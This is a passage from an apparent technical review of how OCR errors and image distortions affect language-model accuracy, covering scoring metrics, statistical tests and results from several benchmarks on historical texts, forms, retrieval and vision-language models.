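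| Answer | "The mayor opened the bridge in 1891" | The model read the sentence correctly, but the year was wrong |

Most tests should keep the instruction clean, since people usually type a clean question about a damaged document. Running the test once with the whole passage damaged and once with the answer left intact shows how much of the drop in score comes from damage to the answer itself. If the damage changes the correct answer to "1891", the researcher must decide in advance how to score a model that replies "1891", since that is an accurate reading of the damaged text.

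The error rate of a whole page is a poor measure of whether the answer survived. In another experiment, Salaun and colleagues altered the image of only a few lines in each assignment. Between the weakest and strongest versions of their most effective attack, Tesseract's character error rate rose from 6.5% to 7.9% for the full page, but from 4.7% to 48.6% for the altered lines.

Some items are impossible to answer even from the clean text. Cao and colleagues removed 73 of their 419 questions because the evidence did not contain enough information. Damage to the text makes other items impossible. The people who check the altered passages should identify these before anyone sees the model's answers, or it will be tempting to blame every failure on an impossible item. An item that becomes unanswerable at one rate of damage should be excluded from the main comparison at every rate, so that all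 the scores cover the same questions. The results should still report how many items were removed, because people searching real archives will encounter such passages.

### When the output should stay the same

Without an answer key, a researcher can still check whether the model gives the same output for both versions. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. It relies on a rule about how the outputs for related inputs should compare. For damaged text, the usual rule is

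if x′ means the same as x, then f(x′) = f(x)

where f is the model, x is the clean text and x′ is the altered text.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 rules of this general type from 44 papers. Its catalogue includes leetspeak, visually similar characters and OCR errors among the changes that should not affect the output. The researchers tried 36 of the rules on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 in about 560,000 tests, always keeping the instruction unchanged. On average, the models broke the rule in 18% of the tests. But when the researchers checked 937 of these violations by hand, only about 60% were real faults. They attribute most of the false alarms to limits of the method. These figures cover all 36 rules, including ones about synonyms and word order, so the rate for character damage alone may differ.

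The rule applies only if the meaning stays the same. If OCR software turns £1,300 into £1,800, a change in the model's answer is not a mistake. The catalogue's entry for OCR errors is therefore too simple, and a researcher who uses it should at least keep the numbers unchanged and check for errors that turn one real word into another.

The rule also fails when the task is about the characters themselves. A program that looks for scam addresses should treat "rnicrosoft.com" differently from "microsoft.com", although many people would read them as the same. Someone who asks for an exact copy of a damaged text wants the damage included. For summaries and other free text, two different outputs can both be correct, so the researcher has to compare their meaning. And if a passage is barely legible, the model's best answer may be that it can't read it.

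Even where the rule holds, a model can follow it and still be wrong. For example, a model that answers "neutral" to everything never breaks it. In one of Cho and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 had to say whether one sentence follows from another, and it changed its answer from "neutral" to "entailment" after a paraphrase. The first answer was right, but the change shows only that at least one of the two was wrong. Known answers are better where they exist, and metamorphic tests are most useful for large unlabelled collections.

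*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) notes that some rules predict a particular change in the output instead of no change. A useful extra test of this kind is to change £1,300 to £1,800 throughout a document. A model that reads the document should now answer £1,800. If it still answers £1,300, it probably remembers the original.

### Accuracy lost and accuracy kept

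The simplest result is the accuracy drop, in percentage points:

drop = clean accuracy − altered accuracy

The share of clean accuracy retained is a ratio instead:

share retained = altered accuracy / clean accuracy

The drop in points and the share of accuracy retained can rank models differently. A model that falls from 90% to 72% loses 18 points and retains 80% of its accuracy, while one that falls from 50% to 38% loses only 12 points but retains 76%. The drop measures how many more answers will be wrong, and the share retained makes it easier to compare models whose accuracy on clean text differs.

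Guessing inflates the share retained. Suppose that a model's accuracy on questions with four choices falls from 40% to 30%. It seems to retain 75%, but guessing alone would give 25%. The model was 15 points above guessing and is now 5 points above it, so it has kept only a third of what it could do. Cao and colleagues corrected for this with the scores from their random-letter control:

(altered accuracy − control accuracy) / (clean accuracy − control accuracy)

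This also accounts for questions a model can answer from memory. GPT-4's 87.8% is on this scale. The measure is unreliable if the clean score is close to the control score. With a control score of 25%, a fall from 27% to 26% would count as losing half the performance.

A test of several models can also check whether the damage changes their ranking. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) used Kendall's τ, which measures how many pairs of models stay in the same order. It is 1 if they all do and −1 if they all swap. The study calls two rankings strictly equivalent if τ is above 0.9. Ten models form 45 pairs, so τ stays above 0.9 only if at most two pairs swap.

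### Exact match and edit similarity

The strictest measure of restored text is exact match, the share of outputs identical to the original. It is easy to understand, but an exact match is much harder to achieve on longer text. If a model restores each character correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it restores all n correctly is pⁿ.

| Length in characters | 99.9% of characters correct | 99.7% of characters correct |
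|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 94% |
| 50 | 95% | 86% |
| 200 | 82% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 5% |

For 200-character passages, a difference of 0.2 percentage points in per-character accuracy becomes 27 points in exact match. A model may therefore seem much weaker than another when it makes only slightly more mistakes. Exact match scores from two tests are comparable only if the passages are about equally long. Real errors tend to cluster, so more passages are perfect than the table suggests, but length still affects the score.

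Normalised edit similarity gives partial credit:

similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

"Modern" and "rnodern" are two edits apart and the longer string has seven characters, so their similarity is 1 − 2/7, or 71%. Unlike CER, similarity stays between 0 and 100%.

Which system scores best can depend on the measure. *DOCOCR-EVAL* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared OCR tools on forms, exam papers and prescriptions. Google Cloud Vision and an OpenAI model tended to do better on normalised similarity and the number of correct words, while PaddleOCR often had a lower CER. Researchers should therefore choose their main measure before they see the results.

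Edit similarity has another weakness in restoration tests, which is that a model can score well by doing nothing. If the damaged text has a CER of 5%, a model that returns it unchanged gets about 95%. Cao and colleagues' recovery rate solves this by measuring how much of the damage the model removed:

recovery rate = (edits before − edits after) / edits before

The formula printed in the paper reverses the two terms in the numerator, which would make the rate negative for every successful repair. A model that reduces 100 errors to 30 has a recovery rate of 70%. A model that turns 10 errors into 12, perhaps because it rewrote some correct words, has a rate of −20%. Several of the weaker models in the study had negative rates. On lightly damaged text, a few unnecessary changes can cancel out most of the repairs. This may be why GPT-4's recovery rate fell below 95% at only one level of damage,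 when 20% of the words were shuffled.

### Counting the answers that change

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions from clean text and from altered text, with these invented results:

| | Right on altered text | Wrong on altered text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on clean text | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Wrong on clean text | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 760 | 240 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 76%, a drop of 4 points. Only the 80 answers that changed contribute to it: 60 turned from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right. If b and c are these two numbers and n is the number of questions, the drop is (b − c) / n and its standard error is

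√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(60 + 20 − 40² / 1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.89 percentage points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 2.3 to 5.7 points.

A common mistake is to treat the two runs as if they used different questions. The standard error is then

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000 + 0.76 × 0.24 / 1,000) ≈ 1.85 percentage points

and the interval is 0.4 to 7.6 points, about twice as wide. This calculation assumes that a model's answer to the clean version tells us nothing about its answer to the altered one. If that were true, we would expect 192 answers to turn from right to wrong and 152 from wrong to right. In fact only 80 changed, because easy questions mostly stayed easy and hard ones stayed hard. Using the same questions removes this variation, but only if the analysis takes the pairs into account.

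McNemar's test asks whether such a result could be chance. If the damage made no difference overall, each changed answer would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) gives the usual statistic:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 40² / 80 = 20

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The exact version of the test calculates the coin-toss probability directly, which is safer when few answers change. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 20 would happen by chance about nine times in a million.

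*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses a one-sided test, which checks only for a loss of accuracy. This test detects small losses more easily than a two-sided one, but the researcher must choose it in advance. It would also miss any improvement in accuracy caused by the altered text.

The drop alone doesn't show how many answers changed. If 160 had turned from right to wrong and 120 from wrong to right, the drop would still be 4 points, but more than a quarter of the answers would have changed. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that large changes in both directions can nearly cancel out. Researchers should report the number of changes in each direction. They can compare these numbers with the changes between two clean runs to see how many are due to the model's ordinary inconsistency.

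This method treats each question as independent evidence. If ten questions concern the same badly scanned page, they will tend to fail together, and the interval will be too narrow. One solution is to draw whole pages at random from the results, with replacement, recalculate the drop, and repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of these recalculated drops gives an interval that allows for the shared pages.

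Testing many combinations also produces false alarms. Five models, four substitution rates and three kinds of damage make 60 comparisons, of which about three would be significant at the 5% level even if the damage had no effect. *FutureBench* (2026), a test of how models handle false information in their prompts, deals with this by naming one comparison as the main test and calling the others exploratory.

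### Why equal error rates can do unequal harm

Even when all these calculations are correct, they can compare texts that are not equally damaged. If one recogniser reads "strategically" as "strategicallv" and another reads the acronym "AGFD" as "ACFD", each has made one substitution. Readers can easily correct the first error, but the second looks like the name of a different agency.

Two papers from October 2026 try to measure this difference. Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, propose semCER, which gives each edit a severity between 0 and 1 instead of counting it as 1:

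semCER = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_q) / m

Here q is the number of edits, s₁ to s_q are their severities and m is the number of characters in the correct text. A letter and its accents count as one character. If every severity were 1, the semCER would equal the ordinary CER. In one of the paper's examples, a line of 35 characters has six edits, which gives a CER of 17.1%. Two of the edits are harmless and the severities add up to 1.90, so the semCER is 5.4%.

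A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash Preview, assigns the severities. It receives the correct text and the OCR output, with one edit marked, and rates how hard it would be for a reader to notice and repair the error. The examples in the table come from the model's instructions.

| Severity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cosmetic | "3pm" becomes "3pM" |
| 0.25 | Obvious error, easy to repair | "improving" becomes "imbroving" |
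| 0.5 | Real word that looks odd in context | "turn left" becomes "turn lift" |
| 0.75 | Noticeable, but not repairable | "13th floor" becomes "23th floor" |
| 1 | Looks correct but is false | "born in 1999" becomes "born in 1989" |

The final severity is the average of the severity levels, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model assigns 70% to the highest level (1) and 30% to the one below (0.75), the severity is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.925.

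Nguyen and Zang used this method to rate 61 million edits from seven OCR systems in 16 languages, then compared a small sample with human judgements in three of the languages. Three to five readers per language rated about 85 single errors and about 180 whole transcriptions. The readers also picked the better transcription in about 175 pairs, all chosen because CER and semCER disagreed on them. The researchers compared semCER with a normalised CER, which ignores capitals, spaces, punctuation and symbols.

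| | English | Vietnamese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single errors: correlation of severity with readers' ratings | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Whole transcriptions: correlation of semCER with readers' ratings | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Whole transcriptions: correlation of normalised CER with readers' ratings | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Disputed pairs: semCER agrees with most readers | 71% | 79% | 78% |
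| Disputed pairs: normalised CER agrees with most readers | 58% | 80% | 60% |

Nguyen and Zang recommend the simpler measure for whole transcriptions, where it did as well as SemCER or better. SemCER is more useful for deciding which errors to check first. When they sorted the single errors by severity, the top 10% contained 81% to 92% as much damage as the 10% that readers considered worst. Sorting by each error's contribution to CER gave 29% to 55%. The advantage on disputed pairs in English and Chinese would be smaller on a random sample, because those pairs were chosen for disagreement.

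The study also measured how often letter errors produce real words. In printed German, 30% of the letter errors made by general vision-language models produced real words, compared with 3% for random errors in the same words. For traditional OCR systems, the figure was 4%, close to the 5% expected by chance. At the same CER, text from a vision-language model can therefore contain far more real-word errors. English print was an exception, with 14% for the vision-language models and 18% for the traditional systems.

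These severities are an imperfect measure of how much errors harm a language model. The readers learned the same five levels as the model, so their agreement doesn't show that the scale measures the right thing. Nguyen and Zang also did not test whether semCER predicts performance on other tasks. semCER rates how recoverable an error is, not how much it matters, so a false birth year gets the maximum severity even if no question is about it. Normalised CER can also miss important errors, because £1.50 and £150 become identical once punctuation is removed.

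### Scoring names, dates and numbers

Mariño, Belzarena and colleagues (2026), in *Entity-Aware Evaluation of OCR Systems for Historical Document Transcription*, measured the details that people search for. They returned to the 175 Uruguayan documents that Gardella and colleagues had used and marked 5,209 mentions of people, dates, places, organisations and identifiers, such as document numbers. They then measured two things:

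- **Entity CER** counts only the character errors inside these mentions.
- **Coverage@k** is the share of mentions that appear somewhere in the OCR text with at most k edits. Coverage@0 requires an exact match.

The table shows some of the 18 results. The CERs differ a little from those Gardella and colleagues reported because Mariño and colleagues pooled the characters of all the documents instead of averaging across pages.

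| System | CER | Entity CER | Exact mentions found | Exact names of people found | Exact identifiers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surya-OCR | 8.2% | 9.9% | 67.2% | 53.3% | 68.1% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 9.8% | 11.5% | 85.4% | 84.9% | 79.2% |
| PP-OCRv5 | 10.7% | 15.1% | 48.3% | 33.2% | 63.1% |
| DocTR | 10.8% | 16.3% | 59.0% | 53.0% | 70.1% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 11.1% | 20.6% | 67.5% | 51.1% | 54.7% |
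| Chandra-OCR 2 | 14.6% | 20.9% | 73.1% | 59.0% | 58.8% |

PP-OCRv5 and MinerU2.5-Pro have almost the same CER, but MinerU preserves 67.5% of the mentions and PP-OCRv5 only 48.3%. Chandra-OCR 2 preserves more than Surya-OCR despite a much higher CER. DocTR preserves fewer mentions than MinerU overall but more of the identifiers, so it might be the better choice for someone looking up file numbers.

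Entity CER largely follows the ordinary CER, and it can be misleading when a recogniser reads a page in a different order. MinerU's entity CER for identifiers was 89.6%, although more than half of them appeared in its output without error. The calculation first aligns the whole page, so if a table comes out in another order, it may compare an identifier with the wrong text. Coverage avoids this problem because it counts a mention found anywhere in the output.

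Allowing a few edits when matching separates small errors from complete failures. With two edits allowed, DocTR rises from thirteenth place to fourth, apparently because many of its errors involve Spanish accents and the letter ñ. This tolerance makes sense for long names, but it would also accept 1985 in place of 1973, so dates and identifiers need an exact match. Coverage also doesn't count invented names, so it doesn't penalise a recogniser for adding people to a list.

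For each question, a program can check whether the exact answer still appears in the damaged passage, then score the questions whose answers survive separately from the rest. For example, the answer might survive in 900 of 1,000 passages, and the model might get 810 of those questions right and 10 of the other 100. Its overall accuracy is 82%, but half of its 180 mistakes are on passages that no longer contain the answer as written.

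## What tests with OCR errors have found

Researchers have tested models on questions and passages containing errors, and on whole collections of scanned documents. Some gave the models a distorted image of the page instead of text. The errors and distortions lowered accuracy in most of these tests, but the size of the loss depends on the task, the scoring and the quality of the "clean" text used for comparison.

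### Errors in the question

In one of the earlier tests of chat models, from 2024, Wang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with subjects from law to physics, and used their extended OcrAug table to add OCR errors to the question sentences. They also made versions with errors typical of speech-recognition software. The results table covers Mistral-7B, a small open model that scored 50.4% on the clean questions.

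| OCR errors: WER | Accuracy | Speech-recognition errors: WER | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4% | 47.2% | 17.2% | 46.6% |
| 14.9% | 46.8% | 19.7% | 46.4% |
| 24.7% | 43.9% | 23.7% | 46.9% |
| 35.0% | 45.3% | 31.5% | 44.3% |

OCR errors cost Mistral between 3 and 7 percentage points. It did slightly better at a WER of 35.0% than at 24.7%, but this means little. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 50%, each score has a standard error of

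√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

and the rise is only 1.4 points. The losses are also larger than they look, because guessing among four choices already gives 25%. At a WER of 24.7%, Mistral kept 87% of its clean accuracy, but only 74% of its margin over guessing.

Wang and colleagues tested three models and concluded that OCR errors do more harm than speech-recognition errors at a similar word error rate (WER). Their figures for Mistral don't clearly support this. At a WER of about 24%, Mistral scored 3 points lower with OCR errors than with speech errors, which could be chance. At about 15% to 17%, the two scores are almost equal. At the highest rates, Mistral scored a point higher with OCR errors, even though the OCR text had more wrong words. On average, it scored 45.8% with OCR errors and 46.1% with speech errors. The claim may still be true of the other two models, ChatGPT-3.5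 and Llama-2-7B.

The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because the speech errors were fairly realistic and the OCR errors were a rough imitation. To produce the speech errors, the researchers trained a small model on the output of a real speech recogniser, but they produced the OCR errors using only a substitution table.

### Questions on historical texts

MultiOCR-QA uses real OCR output. Piryani and colleagues started from a public collection of old books, newspapers and other documents that includes both the OCR text and a corrected version of each passage. They used a language model to write short factual questions from the corrected versions, then added 10,000 existing questions about American newspapers. The dataset has 10,875 questions in English, 10,004 in French and 39,200 in German.

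Six open models from 2024 answered each question twice, once from the corrected text and once from the OCR text. The table shows the percentage of responses that contained the expected answer.

| Model | English, corrected | English, OCR | French, corrected | French, OCR | German, corrected | German, OCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.4 | 48.7 | 54.8 | 43.0 | 15.9 | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.3 | 52.0 | 51.4 | 41.3 | 15.4 | 5.3 |
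| Gemma 2 27B | 53.2 | 49.2 | 52.6 | 42.1 | 11.6 | 4.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 57.9 | 51.4 | 48.3 | 39.0 | 11.2 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.4 | 48.8 | 54.0 | 43.2 | 17.7 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60.0 | 54.3 | 57.6 | 46.1 | 16.4 | 6.5 |

The models lost 4 to 9 points in English and 9 to 12 in French, even though the French OCR text had a lower mean character error rate (5.2%, compared with 9.9% for English). One likely reason is that most of the "corrected" English text still contained errors. GPT-3.5, rather than a person, corrected the text from the American newspapers, which supply all but 875 of the English questions.

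Piryani and colleagues also report results for 513 English questions whose passages have a manually checked transcription. Gemma 2's score fell 12 points on these questions, from 58.1% to 46.2%, compared with 4 points on the full English set. The passages also differ, so the comparison isn't direct, but it suggests that the full set underestimates how much OCR errors lower scores.

The German results are much less reliable. Even with the corrected text, no model scored above 18%. Native speakers rated 100 question-answer pairs in each language on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave the German answers an average of 1.6 for correctness, compared with 3.8 for English and 3.3 for French. Piryani and colleagues blame the many errors left in the German "corrected" text, which carried over into the questions and answers. The steep fall in German accuracy therefore doesn't show that OCR errors do more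 harm in German.

To study the effect of more noise, the researchers sorted the passages in each language by CER and divided them into low, medium and high thirds. The labels are relative to each language. In French, high noise starts at a CER of 5.6%, below the English median of 8.3%, so most English passages would count as high noise in French. The German cut-offs are given as CERs of 84.9% and 89.5%, which can't be right because the median German CER is 26%. They look like word error rates, which have a German median of 87.3%.

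The researchers also grouped the passages by their number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, and tested Gemma 2 on each group. Scores fell most steeply with substitutions in English and French. Insertions did little harm until there were many. For German, the paper describes substitutions as less disruptive in one place and as especially harmful in another.

This does not show that one substitution is worse than one deletion. The median English passage has 61 substitutions, 30 insertions and only 7 deletions, so a passage with "high" substitutions probably contains far more errors than one with "high" deletions. The high-substitution passage may also come from a worse scan, with more errors of every kind. A fairer test would add the same number of each type of error to the same passage.

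The measured effect of OCR errors also depends on the metric. Piryani and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts and gives partial credit for near matches. On this measure, no model lost more than 5.1% of its score in English or 1.8% in French. Mixtral, which the paper calls the most vulnerable model, had the lowest BERTScore to begin with, but its score fell the least in all three languages.

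The gap between the two measures suggests that many of the answers marked wrong copy OCR errors from the passage. In the paper's German example, a model answers that "Bürgermeistet Mousson" read out the report. It identifies the right man but repeats the OCR error in his title. A person would probably understand this answer, but a program that checks for an exact match would reject it.

### Forms and receipts

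A copied misreading does more harm when the answer goes straight into a database. *From Pixels to Pairs* (Anvari, 2026) tested this with 47 forms and 447 receipts. Three OCR engines read each document, and five small open models had to extract labelled values, such as a date or a total. The table shows the percentage of values on the forms that each model extracted exactly, under the right label.

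| Model | Clean text | PaddleOCR | EasyOCR | Tesseract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 22.5 | 13.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 30.8 | 22.1 | 5.7 | 4.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.3 | 29.2 | 6.3 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 24.8 | 5.8 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.3 | 20.7 | 3.9 | 6.8 |

Qwen2.5 did best with clean text, but Mistral did best with PaddleOCR's output. Across all the documents, engines and measures, the top model on OCR text differed from the top model on clean text in 10 of 27 comparisons. Some of these differences could be due to chance, especially with only 47 forms. Still, a ranking on clean text is a poor guide to which small model will do best on scans.

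Character error rate (CER) was also a poor predictor of how well models extracted values. EasyOCR had a lower CER on the forms than Tesseract (50% compared with 55%), yet four of the five models extracted fewer exact values from EasyOCR's text. Both rates are high partly because the engines output lines in a different order from the clean text, which counts as an error even if every letter is right.

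Line order also complicates the comparison with clean text. Four of the five models found more of the field labels in PaddleOCR's text than in the clean version, whose line order Anvari had reconstructed from the position of each text block. The OCR order may have been easier to follow. The losses in the table therefore reflect both misread characters and layout changes, and the layout changes aren't always harmful.

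On one set of 347 receipts, Qwen2.5 found over 99% of the fields in both the clean text and PaddleOCR's output, but the share of values it got exactly right fell from 68.7% to 57.4%. Anvari concludes that OCR errors often leave enough text to identify a field while changing its value. The evidence that the errors change values is good, but the evidence that fields stay identifiable is weaker, because the instructions named all four fields and a model could score 100% for finding them just by repeating their names.

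A model can also make an OCR error harder to notice. One receipt was dated 7/6/2016, which PaddleOCR read as "7/0z018". Qwen2.5 turned this into "7/02/2018". A person would have seen that the OCR output was broken and checked it, but "7/02/2018" looks like an ordinary date. On another receipt, PaddleOCR put the prices in the wrong order, and Qwen2.5 gave three items the wrong price.

### Searching a collection before answering

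In the tests so far, the model always receives the right document. Many real systems first search a large collection and give the model only the passages they find, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). OCR errors can then cause the search to miss the right passage, or cause the model to misunderstand the passage when the search does find it.

*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced OHRBench, a benchmark that measures both steps. It has 8,561 page images from 1,261 documents, including textbooks, contracts and newspapers, with a checked transcription of each page. The researchers used GPT-4o to help write the 8,498 questions and removed those that a model could answer without the documents.

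The first of three tests searched the collection and measured how much of the necessary evidence appeared in the top two passages. The second gave a model the correct page and compared its answer with the expected one using F1, a measure of shared words. The third combined both steps. The table shows averages over two search programs and two small language models, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last two columns give results from the combined test for questions about plain text and about charts.

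| Source of the text | Evidence found | Answers from the correct page | Search and answer | Plain text only | Charts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked transcription | 70.0 | 43.9 | 36.1 | 45.0 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 59.2 | 37.5 | 31.1 | 40.6 | 19.0 |
| MinerU | 50.1 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 41.4 | 9.3 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 55.8 | 35.8 | 29.6 | 38.2 | 22.9 |
| Marker | 56.6 | 35.9 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 10.0 |
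| GOT | 45.4 | 27.8 | 24.6 | 35.3 | 8.2 |

In OHRBench, even the best OCR system, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, lowered the combined score by 5 points, or 14%. But this average includes material that some systems don't transcribe. MinerU and Marker, for example, can't read charts, which explains most of their losses on chart questions. For questions about plain text, MinerU lowered the score by only 3.6 points, or 8%, which is the best estimate from OHRBench of the harm from ordinary recognition errors.

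The scores were low even with a perfect transcription, partly because the models are small and date from 2024. Questions that required joining paragraphs across columns or pages were especially hard.

Zhang and colleagues also separated wrong content, which they call semantic noise, from wrong formatting. They produced semantic noise by distorting the page images at three levels of severity and running three OCR systems on them. For formatting noise, they changed only the markup of the checked transcription, for example by adding bold type, inserting spacing commands into formulas or converting tables to another format.

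To compare wrong content with formatting noise, the study measured the share of questions whose evidence had changed. A question counted as affected if no more than 95% of its evidence still matched. When wrong content affected more than 60% of the questions, the scores of most search programs and models fell by nearly half. Formatting noise barely changed scores on questions about plain text. On questions about tables, formulas and charts, it reduced search scores by up to 12.7% and answer scores by up to 9.1%.

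The scale is rather crude, since a passage that has lost 6% of its evidence counts the same as one that has lost nearly all of it. Wrong content may look worse partly because each affected passage had more damage. Another reason for the difference is that a misread table may contain the wrong numbers, while a table in another format still contains the right ones.

The results for larger models fit this explanation, since a better model can make sense of an unfamiliar format but can't recover a number that is missing from the text. With formatting noise, Qwen2-72B answered correctly despite the changed evidence 9.4 percentage points more often than Qwen2-7B. With wrong content, its advantage was only 3.5 points.

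Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test with newer systems in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*. They chose 570 business documents that are hard to process, such as pages with watermarks, very long receipts and tables that continue across pages. GPT-5 answered questions with an average accuracy of 89.8% when given a correct transcription and 73.5% when given text from PaddleOCR-VL, which had the best average transcription score of the ten OCR systems tested. Another comparison in the paper reports 100% accuracy with correct transcriptions, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain.

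The share of right answers varied widely with the type of document. On pages with watermarks, the ten OCR systems averaged 80.5% for transcription, and 90.2% of the answers were right. On pages where colour, underlining or crossed-out text carries meaning, transcription was slightly better, at 82.9%, but only 52.8% of the answers were right. Transcription and answer scores measure different things, so the gap between them has no precise meaning. But the comparison between document types shows that a transcription score can miss the most important errors.

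This happened with one of the contracts, in which someone had crossed out the original deadline of ninety days and replaced it with sixty. The OCR text reads "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". Every character is correct, so the CER is zero, but the line through "ninety" is missing. The model could not determine which deadline applied and attributed the confusion to drafting errors.

### Newer models and recognisers

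GPT-5 came out in 2025. A limited search of papers published up to October 2026 found no test in which a language model released in 2026 answers questions from OCR text. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) includes DeepSeek V4 and other models from 2026, but it measures how well they correct 94 short passages, not how well they answer questions. The latest models may therefore have smaller losses than those above.

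There is some evidence on models from late 2025, though only with simulated errors. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted spaces inside words, as in "int er nation al". They gave models two copies of a document, one with some lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku got worse as more spaces were added, then partly recovered when spaces separated all the letters. The other models did not show this pattern consistently.

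Tong and colleagues suggest that models can read text either as words or as single letters, and do worst when a passage mixes the two. In a further test, the researchers always put the space after a word's first letter, which greatly reduced the effect on contracts and maths texts.

The researchers describe moderate damage of this kind as typical of OCR, but that seems doubtful. Their lowest rate puts a space in 10% of the gaps between letters, which would split

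1 − (1 − 0.1)^4 ≈ 34%

of five-letter words. Most OCR text is much better than this. The task also makes a difference, because it requires the model to match lines exactly. When the models solved individual maths problems instead, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku stayed near their best scores at every rate.

Gardella and colleagues point out that research on the consequences of OCR errors mostly concerns traditional systems. This leaves a larger gap, because little is known about the effect of the swapped names and added text that newer vision-language recognisers sometimes produce. OHRBench and the study by Sun and colleagues both include such recognisers, but their main results don't separate invented or swapped words from other errors. A fluent sentence with the wrong name gives a model no sign that anything is wrong, so these errors could do more harm than expected from their frequency.

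### Distorted images instead of damaged text

Many current models can also read an image without a separate OCR step. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (Cheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests this ability with a benchmark called OCR-Robust. It has 482 questions about documents, receipts, street signs, handwriting and similar images, and 330 about charts, tables and geometry diagrams. Some answers are written in the image, while others require a calculation or a comparison.

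The researchers distorted each image with glass blur, motion blur, warping, shifted colours and artificial snow, each at three strengths, for a total of 15 conditions. They tested 16 vision-language models and two pipelines in which PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 extracted the text and a language model then used it to answer.

One of their main measures is worst-case retention:

worst-case retention = lowest accuracy in any of the 15 conditions / clean accuracy

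The table uses this measure to calculate the accuracy of several systems in their worst condition, in per cent.

| System | Documents and signs, clean | Documents and signs, worst | Charts and tables, clean | Charts and tables, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7 | 74.3 | 71.5 | 61.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 79.1 | 73.7 | 69.7 | 60.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.7 | 59.7 | 71.8 | 51.5 |
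| GPT-5.1 | 60.6 | 53.4 | 49.7 | 37.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, thinking | 79.7 | 69.7 | 78.2 | 48.8 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 + Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 65.2 | 51.9 | 48.8 | 32.4 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 + GPT-5.1 | 52.9 | 39.8 | 26.4 | 21.2 |

Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest accuracy on clean charts and tables, but its accuracy fell by 29 points in its worst condition. Gemini 3 Flash was less accurate on the clean versions but lost only 10 points. In the worst condition, the systems kept an average of 83% of their accuracy on documents and signs, and 68% on charts, tables and diagrams.

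OCR-Robust measures reading and reasoning together because the model sees the image. If a blurred 3 looks partly like an 8, the model can weigh both possibilities against the rest of the page. A test with damaged text measures how well a model performs after an OCR engine has written "8" and that uncertainty is lost.

A wrong answer on OCR-Robust doesn't show whether the model misread a number or read it correctly and made a mistake in the calculation. Some failures may not involve letters at all. Shifted colours were one of the main causes of the losses on charts and diagrams, and a chart may use colour to show which line belongs to which country. OCR-Robust also has no CER or WER, so its results can't be placed on the same scale as those for damaged text.

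The worst-case figures partly reflect chance, because each is the lowest of 15 scores. Scores vary between runs even on clean images. GPT-5.1 scored 60.6% on the documents and signs in the main test and 61.6% in a follow-up. The strongest distortions may also make some images unreadable, since Cheng and colleagues aimed to keep the text legible at the lower strengths. They say they did not try to imitate real damage, so the scores are better for comparing models than for predicting accuracy on a particular archive.

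Both pipelines did worse than the same language model reading the image directly, even on clean images. This makes sense for a geometry diagram, where most of the information isn't text. Sun and colleagues found the opposite with their business documents. When GPT-5 received images of the retrieved pages instead of PaddleOCR-VL's text, its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 52.9%. Some of those pages are extremely long or have tiny print, so the text may be too small to read once the image is scaled down.

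### OCR errors in training text

OCR errors can also affect a model during training, because developers train some models on digitised books and newspapers. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) measured these errors in a corpus of 3.1 billion Polish words published before 1918. A program flagged words with any of four signs of bad OCR: a stray symbol inside the word, a digit attached to a letter, a capital after a lowercase letter, or four or more letters without a vowel.

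It flagged 1.83% of the words in the scanned texts. To find out how often it flags correct words, the researchers ran it on a smaller collection of clean transcriptions, where it flagged 0.26%. They subtracted this from the first figure and concluded that 1.57% of the scanned words are corrupt.

This is probably an underestimate, because many OCR errors, such as "rnodern", "undvon" and "dear" for "clear", have none of the four signs. The figure also describes the corpus after cleaning, and doesn't show how the remaining errors affect a model. To measure that, researchers need to train the same model on damaged and corrected copies of the same text, then compare the results.

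## What tests with leetspeak and look-alikes have found

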